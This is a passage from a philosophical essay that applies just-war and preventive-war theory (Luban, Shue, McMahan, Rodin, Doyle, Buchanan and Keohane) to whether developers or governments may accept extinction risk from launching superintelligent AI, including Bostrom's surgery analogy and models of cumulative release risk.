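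If safety research makes no progress, *k* is zero and the model's ceiling is 100 per cent, so humanity should launch at once even if it will almost certainly die. This strange result follows from assuming that the background risk never falls. A constant yearly risk guarantees extinction in the end, so any gamble is better than none. But governments can reduce the risk of pandemics and wars by other means, and each success weakens the case for the gamble. If better vaccines and treaties cut the background risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the ceiling falls from 9 per cent to 1 per cent. On Lazar's account of necessity, the gamble must be justified against these measures too.

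AI is also unlikely to remove every other danger. If a yearly risk *c* remains after a successful launch, humanity can no longer hope to survive forever, so the goal becomes maximising its expected years of survival. The ceiling is then (*b* − *c*)/(*b* + *k*).

If AI removes half the background risk, the ceilings halve to about 0.5 and 4.5 per cent, and the waits grow to about 37 and 15 years. If it removes only a tenth, the ceilings are about 0.1 and 0.9 per cent, and the waits are 53 and 31 years. *c* also includes any lasting danger that AI creates, such as new weapons. If *c* is as large as *b*, AI is no use as a defence and the ceiling is zero.

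So far the calculation has treated a death caused by AI as being as bad as one caused by a pandemic. A lesser-evil justification usually requires more than a net reduction in deaths. If a measure must avert five times as much harm as it causes, as in the earlier example of a preventive war, the original ceilings of 1 and 9 per cent fall to about 0.2 and 1.8 per cent. A defender of the launch could reply that the people AI would endanger are also the people it might protect, which is not true of most civilians in a preventive war.

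### Bostrom's surgery analogy

Bostrom reaches much higher figures. He objects to comparing the building of superintelligent AI to Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play is safe. He thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation may kill him, but he will die without it. He can wait for a better surgeon, but he might die before finding one. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligent AI could cure disease and reverse ageing.

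He begins with a choice between launching AI now and never launching it. People alive today can expect to live about 40 more years on average. If AI reduced everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97 per cent, because (1 − 0.97) × 1,400 is about 40.

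The general formula also allows for better lives as well as longer ones. If *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after, then launching is better if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

The threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If AI raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good.

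Bostrom also considers delay as an alternative to acting now or never. His calculation has the same form as Binder's, but uses the ordinary death rate of 2.5 per cent a year in place of the chance of a global catastrophe. If safety research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the ceiling on acceptable risk is about 19 per cent. It is best to wait eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, and about nine years if it starts at 50 per cent.

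The best wait is longest when safety research reduces the risk slowly, but fast enough to make waiting worthwhile. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50 per cent. If research removes only 1 per cent of it a year, waiting achieves so little that an immediate launch is best. If research removes 90 per cent a year, the best wait is twenty months.

Bostrom adds that waiting longer is usually better if people care less about distant years of life, or would not risk the years they have for a chance of many more. Giving priority to the old, the sick and the poor favours an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study, so he thinks it is often best to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using the system widely, an approach he calls "swift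 to harbor, slow to berth". But he warns that a badly run pause could shift the work to less careful developers or become a permanent ban. He also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Almost all of these results depend on ageing and disease. The 2.5 per cent figure comes from ordinary life expectancy. Adding a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophe that AI would prevent raises the 19 per cent ceiling by only about half a percentage point. If AI instead prevented the catastrophe but did nothing about ageing, Bostrom's 97 per cent threshold would fall to about 4 per cent, and the ceiling, once we allow for delay, would be below 1 per cent.

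Even if Bostrom is right about medicine, his paper does not show that future pandemics or wars justify accepting the risk from AI. The surgery analogy works for ageing because the patient is already ill. A person with no symptoms who faces a small yearly chance of a fatal disease might still be wise to have an operation, since a yearly chance of 1 per cent comes to about one in three over forty years. But he would want a much safer operation than a dying man would, and he would first ask about less dangerous treatments.

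Bostrom also accepts that an effective treatment for ageing, developed without superintelligent AI, could justify waiting much longer. When critics raised other ways to extend life, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline for people now alive.

### Critics of the surgery analogy

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds it alarming that Bostrom considers only people alive today. Bostrom made his name partly by arguing that the enormous number of people who may live in the future gives us a strong reason to prevent extinction. If those people count, a failed AI launch is not comparable to ageing, because it could leave nobody alive, whereas children take the place of those who die of ageing.

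Häggström also objects that Bostrom calculates what would be good for people while largely ignoring what they want. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life. One reader replied that they would accept 1 per cent and seriously consider 20. Häggström answered that somebody should at least ask people before setting the world on fire. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

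Bostrom has replied to critics that he does not endorse counting only existing people as a complete moral view. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He adds that governments usually take an even narrower view, since they care little about people in other countries. Häggström expected such a reply and regards it as a way of avoiding responsibility. The reply is a fair defence of the calculations but is less convincing about the analogy, because Bostrom's abstract opens by saying without qualification that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery.

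Another objection concerns the 97 per cent probability. In a footnote, Bostrom says that we can also read the probability as the share of humanity that a launch would be expected to kill. One critic therefore imagined a launch certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life each. Average life expectancy is the same as in Bostrom's case, but almost everyone would think this launch monstrous. If future generations matter even slightly, it is still better than Bostrom's gamble, because some people are sure to survive.

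Bostrom answered that he had never called a 97 per cent risk acceptable. He had only shown that life expectancy rises if the risk is lower than that, and his later models include other considerations. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the results are the same. Many moral philosophers would agree. But it is hard to limit this distinction to the critic's example, because launching a superintelligent AI is also something people do, while ageing and most pandemics happen to them. If the distinction matters, it counts against the launch, and a calculation of life expectancy leaves it out.

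### Risk that accumulates across releases

Binder's model has a single launch, after which the danger is over. Bostrom admits there may be no such moment, but thinks his conclusions should also apply to a more gradual process. In practice, companies release one model after another, and each might carry some risk without ending the dangers that came before it.

In a 2025 paper written just before OpenAI released GPT-5, Häggström warns that if a 2 per cent risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and for each new model from OpenAI's competitors. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98 to the power of *n*, which falls below one half at the thirty-fifth release. For the total risk of thirty-five releases to stay at 2 per cent, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06 per cent.

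Aaronson's 2 per cent was the most he would accept for the whole bargain, so this does not refute him. But the figure cannot guide a decision on a particular release unless somebody adds up the risk from all the companies' releases. The timing calculation also changes. If companies release ten models a year and each carries a 0.1 per cent risk, AI adds about 1 per cent a year to the background risk, as much as the higher of the two background risks that a launch was supposed to end.

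The risks may not be independent. If ten models have caused no catastrophe, a similar eleventh model is probably less dangerous than it would otherwise have seemed, and the total risk will grow more slowly than Häggström's calculation suggests. How much slower depends on how similar the new model is. But companies release a new model largely because it can do things the old ones could not, and people worry about those new abilities.

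In Häggström's own analogy, you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to open, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. It would be insane to agree. But if one of the passengers were bleeding to death and the hospital was on the other side, the jump might be reasonable. Häggström and Bostrom disagree partly about whether humanity's present situation is a comparable emergency.

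### Is a standing risk a present threat?

Ageing clearly threatens people already. Pandemics and wars are harder to classify. There is some chance of one every year, and it could begin tomorrow, so in one sense the danger is as present as it will ever be. But the same yearly probability can describe very different situations. The missiles for a nuclear war are already in their silos, and one order could launch them tonight. An engineered pandemic may depend on a pathogen that nobody has made and a person who has not yet thought of making it. It seems odd to say that such a pandemic already threatens us, even if we knew it was as likely in any given year as nuclear war.

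On Ferzan's view, a standing risk does not justify self-defence, because a probability is not an act of aggression. A government preparing a nuclear attack would be an aggressor, but this would justify force against that government, not a measure that endangered everyone on Earth. Such a measure would need something like Steinhoff's emergency justification, which has stricter rules.

Walzer's test fits nuclear war better than it fits pandemics. Nuclear powers have prepared for nuclear war and threaten to use their weapons under certain conditions. But the test also requires that waiting greatly magnify the risk, and a standing risk by definition stays about the same from year to year. Each year of waiting adds another year's risk, which is a reason to act at some point but not a reason to act immediately.

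People who treat imminence only as evidence of necessity need not decide whether the threat is present. They can ask whether acting now is better than acting later, and Binder's model is one way to answer that question. Vergara's proposal, which replaces nearness with certainty, gives no clear answer, because any standing risk becomes nearly certain over a long enough period and Vergara does not say how long a period to use. For example, a risk of 0.1 per cent a year is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe this year but has a 95 per cent chance of causing one within three thousand years.

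The expected-harm view is the most favourable to accepting AI risk now. With eight billion people alive, a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths a year, whether or not anyone calls it a threat. A launch with a 1 per cent transition risk adds 80 million expected deaths, which it would offset in ten years if it ended the background risk entirely. But anyone who counts those eight million deaths as a reason to hurry AI has to give them the same weight in other decisions. Under Blum and Luban's rule of minimum consistency, a government that cites future pandemics as its reason for hurrying AI, while spending little on vaccines or on detecting new diseases, should suspect that it wants the AI for some other reason.

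## The view that no state or company may decide on prevention alone

A government that suspects its own motives may still be unable to correct them. Officials can sincerely overestimate a threat because they are frightened or because it serves their ambitions. Some writers therefore accept that preventive action can be justified in principle, but argue that whoever wants to take it may not decide alone whether it is justified. They want a rule that we could accept even if our enemies used it, or a body that can check the justification before anyone acts.

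### Why a general licence would cause too many wars

Walzer feared that states that accepted the usual case for preventive war would fight "innumerable and fruitless wars". In *Preventive War*, David Luban (2004) turns this fear into a test for rules. He asks what would happen if most states believed in a rule and therefore followed it most of the time. A rule doesn't fail this test just because some states would ignore it, since that is true of every rule.

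Luban applies the test to a simple licence, under which a state may attack a growing threat whenever it would do better to fight now than to wait. This would permit an enormous number of wars. Even Henry Kissinger warned in 2002 against making prevention a principle open to every nation. Luban lists pairs of states that could have attacked each other whenever one saw a military opportunity, such as India and Pakistan, Israel and Syria, and Ethiopia and Eritrea. The United States and the Soviet Union would have had the same right during the Cold War.

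Many preventive wars would rest on judgements about a rival's intentions, which people make badly. Reasonable officials disagree about those intentions, and few people think clearly when the stakes are so high. Even the rival's leaders may not know what they will want in five years. Once the war has been fought, nobody can find out what the enemy would otherwise have done.

The licence would also create some of the danger it was meant to remove. If two rivals may each attack the other as a potential threat, that permission alone makes each of them a potential threat. Luban borrows an image from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two armed people must each consider shooting in self-defence because the other may be considering the same. Luban puts less weight on the risk that dishonest governments could abuse the licence, because his other objections apply even to honest ones.

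A supporter of preventive war can answer that the war is coming anyway and will be worse later, so a permissive rule might save lives overall. Luban replies that we can't test this by experiment and can only look at history. In the first half of the twentieth century, states went to war when they thought it was in their interest, with terrible results for Europe. This evidence is weaker than he suggests, because those states didn't limit themselves to fighting real threats. But a government that wants a war can usually persuade itself that a threat is real, so a permissive rule might not have restrained them much.

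### The exception for rogue states

Luban would make an exception for preventive war against "rogue states", largely because Britain and France might have prevented the Second World War by attacking Hitler's Germany in 1935 or 1936, before it had finished rearming. He identifies rogue states by their militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it and a growing ability to threaten others. He argues that an attack by such a state is already imminent if we measure imminence by probability instead of time, and suggests 80 per cent as a possible threshold.

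He then narrows the exception in several ways:

- **Only the likely victim may fight.** Luban thought that any new Iraqi weapons would have threatened Iran or perhaps Israel, so the exception did not cover the American and British invasion.
- **The threat must be of armed attack.** Japan depended on imported raw materials that the American navy could have cut off. If a threat to prosperity were enough, Luban says, Japan would have been justified in attacking Pearl Harbor.
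- **The danger must come from what the other state means to do.** A doctrine that treated every cause of death alike would let states attack a country for its greenhouse gas emissions.

Luban also does not allow small yearly risks to be added up to reach the 80 per cent threshold, although a yearly chance of 10 per cent would pass it in about fifteen years. When the yearly chance is this low, the enemy probably does not currently intend to attack, and the risk probably comes mostly from accidents or a later change of mind. The background risk of pandemics and nuclear war adds up in the same way, so its long-run total would not justify preventive force under Luban's exception.

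The exception is narrowly defined but hard to apply in time. Luban himself points out that in a 1937 book, a year after German troops entered the Rhineland, Churchill wrote that Hitler might yet prove to be one of the great figures who enrich human history. Luban also reserves the decision for the likely victim, the government that has the most to fear and is most likely to exaggerate the danger.

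In Shue (2005), *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, the philosopher Henry Shue treats Luban as largely defending the Bush administration. That is unfair, because Luban rejects the general licence, but Shue's main criticism applies to the exception too. He thinks the rule against striking first makes everyone safer because if I do not expect you to attack, I have no need to attack first, and once you know that, you have less reason to attack me.

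An exception harms this arrangement unless it is limited to enemies who will attack us whatever we do. Threatening such enemies gives them no new reason to attack. Shue calls them "predatory" and thinks that some terrorists are like this. But in practice "rogue state" meant any government that the Bush administration chose to call one, and in 2005 Shue knew of no government unconditionally committed to attacking the United States. John Bolton, then a State Department official, even defended the invasion of Iraq partly on the ground that Saddam Hussein had kept a "coterie" of scientists. Shue guesses that at least half the world's governments employ scientists who could build a nuclear weapon.

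A vague threat can be useful in deterrence, because an enemy who does not know which actions would bring retaliation may be more cautious, but a vague threat of preventive attack frightens governments that had no plan to attack and gives them a reason to make one. So a government can't make itself safer by treating too many states as threats. It needs to know exactly which states are predators, and Shue doubts that intelligence agencies can tell it, since the American ones failed to foresee even the collapse of the Soviet Union.

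Luban could fairly answer that his criteria concern what a government has done, not what its enemies call it. But somebody still has to apply those criteria, and a government with reason to fear being judged a rogue has the same reason to strike first as a government that has already been judged one.

### Rules that others could use against us

Critics of the Bush administration pointed out that its charges against Iraq also applied to the United States. McMahan generalizes from this that the conditions for preventive war must be ones whose results we could accept if everybody applied them.

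Allowing preventive war only against unjust threats would not protect the United States from attack, because in McMahan's view it had intervened unjustly in Chile and Guatemala, committed aggression in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, and sponsored terrorism in Nicaragua and El Salvador. Luban's criteria would protect it somewhat better. In the 1980s, Nicaragua's government could have cited America's record of violence and its military build-up. It would certainly also have tried to show that an American attack was 80 per cent likely and that American ideology glorified war, but it would have struggled to show either.

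The consistency test can therefore reject a bad rule, but it can't ensure that people apply a good one honestly. Most people trust their own country's motives, so even with a perfect set of conditions, countries would fight many wars that didn't meet them. This is the best reason to have someone other than the interested party decide.

### Authorisation, review and penalties

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane designed a procedure for this. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), they argue that the aim should be to protect the basic rights of all people, not only the security of the state that wants to act. Their procedure has several steps:

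1. A state that proposes a preventive war enters into a contract with a diverse group of other states.
2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council and agrees in advance to let an impartial body judge its conduct.
3. If the Council approves, the state may act.
4. Afterwards, the impartial body examines whether the state's claims were accurate and whether it used proportionate force. It also examines the claims of the states that opposed the war.
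5. Whichever side the review finds at fault pays a penalty.

A state that had attacked without justification would owe compensation and lose much of its control over any territory it occupied. Since a powerful state might refuse to pay, Buchanan and Keohane suggest making it place assets in escrow beforehand, an arrangement the United States and Iran used in settling the hostage crisis in 1981. According to *Grasping neither war nor peace* (Banta, 2018), if the review vindicated the war, the states that had stayed out might have to pay for reconstruction or help keep the peace.

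A permanent member of the Security Council could veto a review that went against it, so Buchanan and Keohane propose that the Council agree in advance to treat votes on the review as procedural, since procedural votes need nine of the fifteen members and cannot be vetoed. If a veto blocks the war, the state that proposed it could take its case to a coalition of democratic states that would hold its own reviews.

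Strong states might accept all this because they want help from other countries. The Security Council approved the 1991 Gulf War, and other countries paid about 80 per cent of its cost. The Council did not approve the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the United States at first paid more than 80 per cent of the cost itself. But the prospect of help gives a state little reason to submit if it can afford to fight alone.

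The review would work best on claims about the present. If a government says that an enemy has a secret weapons factory, inspectors can later find out whether it existed, but not whether the enemy would have used the weapons. If a 10 per cent chance of an enormous attack justified a war, then nine times out of ten no attack would have come anyway, and the states that opposed the war would usually look right even though they were wrong. Buchanan and Keohane partly allow for this by having the reviewers judge whether the decision was reasonable as well as whether the facts were correct, but judging reasonableness brings back many of the disagreements that the review was supposed to settle.

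The philosopher Steven Lee sees a deeper fault in the scheme. In *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005), he argues that if a state has not begun to attack anyone, it has done nothing to make itself liable to attack, and approval from other states cannot change that. He also thinks it is a mistake to model preventive war on humanitarian intervention, which aims to stop a government from abusing its own people. He denies that the body which would examine the evidence beforehand is a real court. It might become one over time, but it would give no legal cover to states that want to act now.

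The objection about liability is strong against attacking a state that has merely grown more powerful. It is weaker if the state's leaders have already begun to prepare an unjust war, though their soldiers may know nothing about it. The second case is closer to what Buchanan and Keohane have in mind.

In the conference paper *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, Lee considers whether procedural conditions could at least prevent the bad effects of a permissive rule. He thinks one preventive war makes the next more likely, because it weakens the norm and gives later aggressors an excuse. A flat ban on the first use of force draws a clear line, while a rule with exceptions depends on controversial judgements. Adding conditions only changes which judgements people argue about.

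A procedure can improve the decision to start a war without making the war much easier to control. Banta raises a problem that neither side had discussed much. A preventive war often has to replace a government, and people in the defeated country may see themselves as innocent victims, whatever the Security Council decided. He considers a case in which the Council had approved the 2003 invasion of Iraq under a scheme of this kind, and concludes that the scheme would not have done enough to limit the harm that followed.

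Even so, the scheme won some support from writers who oppose a general licence. Banta reports that by 2007 Luban agreed with its general direction and objected mainly that the institutions did not exist. Shue thought it could do much to reduce the mutual fear of surprise attack.

### Doyle's four standards and the Security Council

The political scientist Michael Doyle wanted something that governments could use with the institutions they already had. He finds Webster's standard too strict, and could think of only one case that came close to meeting it, when the Netherlands acted against Japan in December 1941. He thinks the Bush doctrine far too loose. In his book *Striking First*, he proposes judging preventive action by four standards, which Wachter, in *Doyle Addresses Issue of preemptive Strikes in New Book*, summarises:

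| Standard | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Lethality | How much harm would the threat do? |
| Likelihood | How probable is it? |
| Legitimacy | Is the response proportionate, as limited as possible and open to discussion with other states? |
| Legality | How far does the response comply with existing law? |

Under legality, Doyle also asks whether the threatening state has broken the law. He approves of the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 but thinks an invasion would have been wrong. He rejects the invasion of Iraq because sanctions were already working.

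A high score on one standard can make up for a low score on another. This brings back the main difficulty with expected harm, because a threat could be terrible enough to make up for being very unlikely. In *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, McMahan agrees with most of Doyle's proposals but points out that none of the four standards covers whether the people under attack are liable to be attacked.

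Doyle relies on procedure to limit these risks. In Carnegie Council's *Striking First* (2008), a transcript of a discussion about the book, he imagines that a terrorist group with a history of attacks has bought a nuclear weapon and the country sheltering the group will not act. He says the American president should first go to Congress and then to the Security Council. If a member vetoes action without good reason, the president should ask Congress to declare war, try diplomacy once more and then order a strike that is as narrow as possible. A national commission and an international one would investigate afterwards.

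The lawyer Harold Koh, who took part in the same discussion, accepts all of this except the right to go ahead after a veto. He expects states to use that exception so broadly that the rule would no longer restrain them. In 2000, he spent three days in meetings with the North Korean leader Kim Jong-il, who had weapons and made many threats. Koh says that a clever lawyer could have used those meetings to satisfy all four standards, though attacking North Korea would have been a terrible idea. He warns that if every state may apply the standards for itself, the decision falls to "the least rational calculator".

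Koh prefers a complete ban and argues that a leader who believes he must break it can do so and defend himself afterwards, like a driver who runs a red light to save a bus full of children. Doyle answers that this encourages a president to decide alone and explain later, when it would be better to make him argue his case first. Both identify real dangers, but Koh's driver will have to face a judge, while the leader of a great power can usually avoid one. A ban that allows for excuses afterwards may therefore restrain the strongest states least.

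The United Nations' *A more secure world* (2004), the report of the panel that accepted force against imminent attacks, says states should take other threats to the Security Council, which already has the power to deal with them. The panel did not want to rewrite Article 51. It recommended that the Council ask whether the threat is serious, whether the purpose is proper, whether other measures would fail, whether the force is the minimum necessary, and whether acting is likely to do more harm than waiting. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Addresses Global Security Issues*, the panel also urged the Council to consider acting early against threats that were "urgent but non-imminent", such as terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction.

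Doyle's complaint about vetoes also applies here. The panel thought governments should make the Council work better instead of looking for alternatives. That is reasonable long-term advice, but it offers little help to a state that has to decide this year.

The United Nations panel also counted infectious disease as a threat to international security. It recommended rebuilding public health systems and giving the World Health Organization more money to detect and respond to outbreaks. So governments already have a collective way to deal with pandemics that have not begun, and it does not require anyone to put the whole world at risk.

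### AI developers as judges in their own case

A company that launches a dangerous AI system to prevent future disasters is much like a state that claims a right to preventive war. It estimates the background risk, the transition risk and the chance that its system will end the background risk. It receives a large share of the benefit if it is right, but everyone else suffers too if it is wrong. The 2023 forum essay *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* compared this to staking another person's life on a bet, and argued that the person's possible share of the winnings does not make the bet acceptable.

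The company can reply that it is not attacking anyone, and that inventors have never needed the world's permission. One reader of the essay objected that its argument would also apply to industrialisation. This is a good objection to requiring a global vote on every invention, but it is much less persuasive when a mistake could kill everyone, since people elsewhere could not correct it or claim damages. A national regulator would be a better judge than the company, but it would still answer to only a small part of the people at risk.

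This problem gets worse as the number of developers grows. Suppose a launch is too dangerous, and each of ten developers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe enough. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one launches is about 65 per cent. The most optimistic developer then makes the decision, much as Koh feared that the least rational state would make decisions about war.

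A rival government may see such a project as a threat to itself. The 2023 essay warned that states might strike first even against a project to build an AI that reliably did what its makers wanted, because they would not want to live under its makers' values. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the leading powers can already deter one another from making an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, because rivals would sabotage the project. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. RAND, an American research organisation, has also studied the risk of preventive attacks over AI.

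The analogy is imperfect because nuclear deterrence threatens a state that uses its weapons, whereas this policy threatens a state for building an AI system. That makes it closer to preventive war, so Shue's warning applies to it. Governments would need to know which projects might provoke an attack, but AI systems improve gradually and nobody has agreed when a project becomes a bid for dominance. A vague threat could lead developers to hide their work or rush to finish it, and lead their governments to prepare an attack of their own.

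Luban's exception would rarely cover such an attack. The attacker would need strong evidence that the other state was likely to use its AI for armed aggression, so fear of a rival's economic lead or of an accident would not be enough. In later work that Banta quotes, Buchanan describes the proper targets of preventive war more broadly, as those "wrongfully imposing a dire risk", which might include a reckless AI project. But he would still require the attacker to submit its evidence to others first.

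A developer who relies on expected harm has more trouble objecting to a preventive attack. It may think that a launch with a 1 per cent transition risk makes up for the danger within ten years. But a rival government might put the risk at 10 per cent, or 800 million expected deaths, and then even a war that killed millions might look like the lesser harm. If the developer may act on its own estimate, it is hard to see why the rival may not do the same. This justifies neither the attack nor the launch, but it gives the developer a selfish reason to want a common rule, since letting everyone act on their own estimates would also let others stop the developer.

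### Agreed limits on AI capabilities

A common rule might bar companies from building AI systems above a set level of capability until they show that they have adequate safeguards. Such a rule would pass part of the consistency test, because the same limit would apply to every company that agreed to it. A limit that anyone could check would also come closer to the clear line that Lee and Shue want, though the companies would first need a measure of capability that is hard to game. Deciding what counts as an adequate safeguard is harder. If each company decides for itself, or a few companies decide for one another, people who stand to gain from going ahead will still be making the decision.

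Buchanan and Keohane's scheme would put that decision before outsiders, but it would need changing for AI. Its penalties deter governments by making them fear the review that follows a mistake, and there would be no review after a launch that killed everyone. A successful launch would not prove that the risk had been low, since a launch with a 20 per cent chance of disaster succeeds four times out of five. Almost all the checking would therefore have to happen before launch. The Security Council could in theory do it, but the United States and China both have vetoes and companies in the AI race.

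## Whether the people put at risk have lost any protection against harm

Outsiders reviewing an AI launch in advance would need to know what kind of justification to look for. Someone defending himself may do far more harm to his attacker than to a passer-by, because the attacker has made himself liable to harm. A company that wants to rely on the more permissive rules for harming attackers has to show that the people it endangers have also made themselves liable. Philosophers' views on prevention first diverge over whether and how people can become liable before they attack anyone.

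### Rodin's objection

David Rodin thinks most preventive wars put at risk people who have not lost their protection against harm. In *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence?*, an interview with Gildea, he starts from the idea that people have an equal right not to be killed by one another. In his view, a person keeps this right until they responsibly begin a wrongful attack, and the person they attack may use force only then. Rodin's example is the film *Minority Report*, in which the police arrest people for murders that clairvoyants have foreseen. Some of those people have not yet formed any intention to kill, so they keep their rights even if the forecast is infallible.

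Like Steinhoff, Rodin thinks the harm itself can be a long way off. What matters is that somebody has set the attack in motion.

As McMahan states it, the objection to preventive war is that it has no legitimate targets. In traditional just war theory, people become legitimate targets by actively posing a threat, which is why soldiers at war may be attacked and civilians may not. But if the enemy's soldiers were already posing a threat, the war would not be preventive. So a preventive war can only be fought against people the theory forbids us to attack.

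One answer is that hostile states have usually done something. Supporters of the United States' 2026 war with Iran, for example, could point to Iran's threats and its enrichment of uranium. A declared intention to attack, combined with preparations to do so, looks like a conspiracy. Rodin replies with what he calls the conspiracy paradox. If declaring and preparing are wrong enough to justify force, a state with a public doctrine of preventive war has done the same wrong. Its enemy may therefore attack it, so the enemy's preparations are legitimate and no longer justify the preventive war. In a 2007 chapter that Byrne (2011) reviews, Rodin adds that modern armies plan offensive operations all the time, so most states are actively preparing for war in some sense.

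Luban disagreed and, according to Byrne, compared preventive war to how a law-governed state investigates, arrests and punishes conspirators. Police who plan a raid on a gang are not a gang themselves, and a plan to use force only against plotters is different from a plot. This seems to remove the contradiction, but the practical difficulty remains. The police answer to a court, whereas two governments that suspect each other will each see their own plans as a police raid and the other's as a plot.

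Rodin does not think a state must wait until a nuclear missile is in the air. He might have been satisfied by strong evidence that Iran either had nuclear weapons or was very close to having them, and was very likely to use them. He thinks nobody had such evidence.

### McMahan on liability before an attack

McMahan takes the objection seriously but argues against it, starting with the case of punishment. If the only purpose of punishment were to protect people from future crimes, most of us would still refuse to punish someone who had committed no crime, even if a test could predict crimes better than a past conviction does. So committing a crime makes a person liable to punishment, as well as being evidence that he is dangerous.

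But conspiracy and some kinds of preparation are crimes even before the main crime is committed. In his comment on Doyle, McMahan argues that people who plan and prepare a crime have already raised the risk to their victims, so they have no justified complaint if others stop them by force. He thinks the same is true in war. He proposes replacing the traditional rule with one that makes people liable if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat, which they can be long before they carry it out.

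McMahan's clearest example is a husband who is holding his wife captive and will leave in two days for a year's military service. He is drunk, violently jealous and increasingly menacing, but he has not yet attacked her. Two days of captivity alone would not justify killing him, but McMahan thinks she may kill him in his sleep if she reasonably believes that her life is at serious risk. By holding her captive, he has made himself liable to defensive force, and the threat to her life makes killing him proportionate. The captivity matters because it makes a later attack easier and more likely. McMahan thinks that if Iraq had possessed illegal weapons in 2003, those weapons might have made it liable in a similar way.

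A person can also become liable to be harmed by planning, as the enemy does in the Paralysis Case. McMahan thinks Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor came close to such a case. Iraq was still officially at war with Israel, and a government newspaper in Baghdad had said the reactor was meant for use against "the Zionist enemy". Israel also targeted a building and timed the raid to endanger as few people as possible.

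In McMahan's most controversial version of the Paralysis Case, your enemy has decided to kill you but has made no plans. He tells you this because he wants you to know that he has won. McMahan thinks you may kill him if you have no other reliable way to survive. By forming the intention, your enemy has forced you to choose between killing him and facing a high risk of being murdered. His telling you only gives you evidence of that intention.

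Ferzan requires an act of aggression, not just an intention, and she has a point. On McMahan's view, a man who decided to murder you and changed his mind a few hours later might have lost his right to life in the meantime. McMahan accepts that we can hardly ever know other people's intentions well enough to act on them. He says an infallible "intentionometer" would profoundly change the ethics of prevention.

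### Soldiers who know of no plan

Even if a government's leaders are liable, a preventive war mostly kills other people. In McMahan's Unmobilized Military example, a country's leaders are secretly planning to attack us in a year, while their soldiers train at their bases, unaware of the plan. Killing the leaders would not help, because their unknown successors would take it as proof that we were the aggressors. We can prevent the war only by attacking the army.

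People do not lose their protection against harm just because they are soldiers. An American soldier who went to a Swedish army base today and killed a soldier there would be committing murder. Nor do they lose it just because they will fight us later. In a long war against a country with conscription, we could predict that pupils in their last years of school would soon be fighting us, but it would be wrong to kill them now. McMahan also rejects the idea that soldiers are liable because they would obey an unjust order. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, many ordinary people obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. If being ready to obey were enough to make someone liable, most people would be liable.

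McMahan's tentative solution is that the soldiers share responsibility for the threat because of two facts taken together. They chose to enlist, or at least allowed the army to conscript them, and so committed themselves to obey. Their leaders are also in fact planning an unjust war.

On this view, a soldier who joined the army of a peaceful democracy for admirable reasons may be liable because of what his government is secretly doing, while one who joined the army of a recent aggressor may not be if its leaders have quietly given up aggression. McMahan calls this bad moral luck. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that people lose their rights through their own conduct, since the deciding fact is something other people have done without the soldier's knowledge.

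The solution also does not cover every soldier. Some may have joined at gunpoint, others would refuse to fight an unjust war, and many will have left before the attack. An attacker cannot tell which soldiers these are. Liability comes in degrees, too. Soldiers who joined the army of an aggressive dictatorship could have expected unjust orders, so they are more responsible than soldiers who had no reason to expect them. A threat barely serious enough to justify attacking the dictatorship's soldiers would therefore not justify attacking the others.

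McMahan concludes that a preventive war can be just in principle but will very rarely be justified in practice. Such a war nearly always involves deliberately killing people who have little or no liability, so it could be justified only if not fighting would be disastrous, counting everyone's interests impartially. He and Rodin therefore disagree more about theory than about actual wars.

### States already guilty of aggression

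The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius offered an older argument for allowing some preventive action. He thought a state could not attack solely to forestall a distant danger, but could deal with such a danger while punishing a crime that had already begun. McMahan takes him to mean that a state which has started a criminal war also becomes liable to measures against its future threats. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, for instance, the countries fighting to expel it might also have been allowed to destroy weapons Iraq could have used in a later war. McMahan and the philosopher Robert McKim defended a view of this kind in 1993. McMahan later doubted it, though he thinks the philosopher Thomas Hurka has defended it ably.

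On this view, much depends on how closely the old wrong has to be connected to the new threat. In his interview with Gildea, Rodin says that Iran had sponsored attacks on Israel and sometimes on American troops, and that most just war theorists would allow necessary and proportionate force to stop them. A follower of Grotius might go further and allow the destruction of Iran's nuclear programme. But hostile states have nearly always done something wrong recently, so if any past attack were enough to justify preventive force, the ban on preventive war would have little effect. McMahan's example of the captive wife suggests a better limit, which is that the earlier wrong must itself make the later attack more likely.

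### From defence to lesser evil

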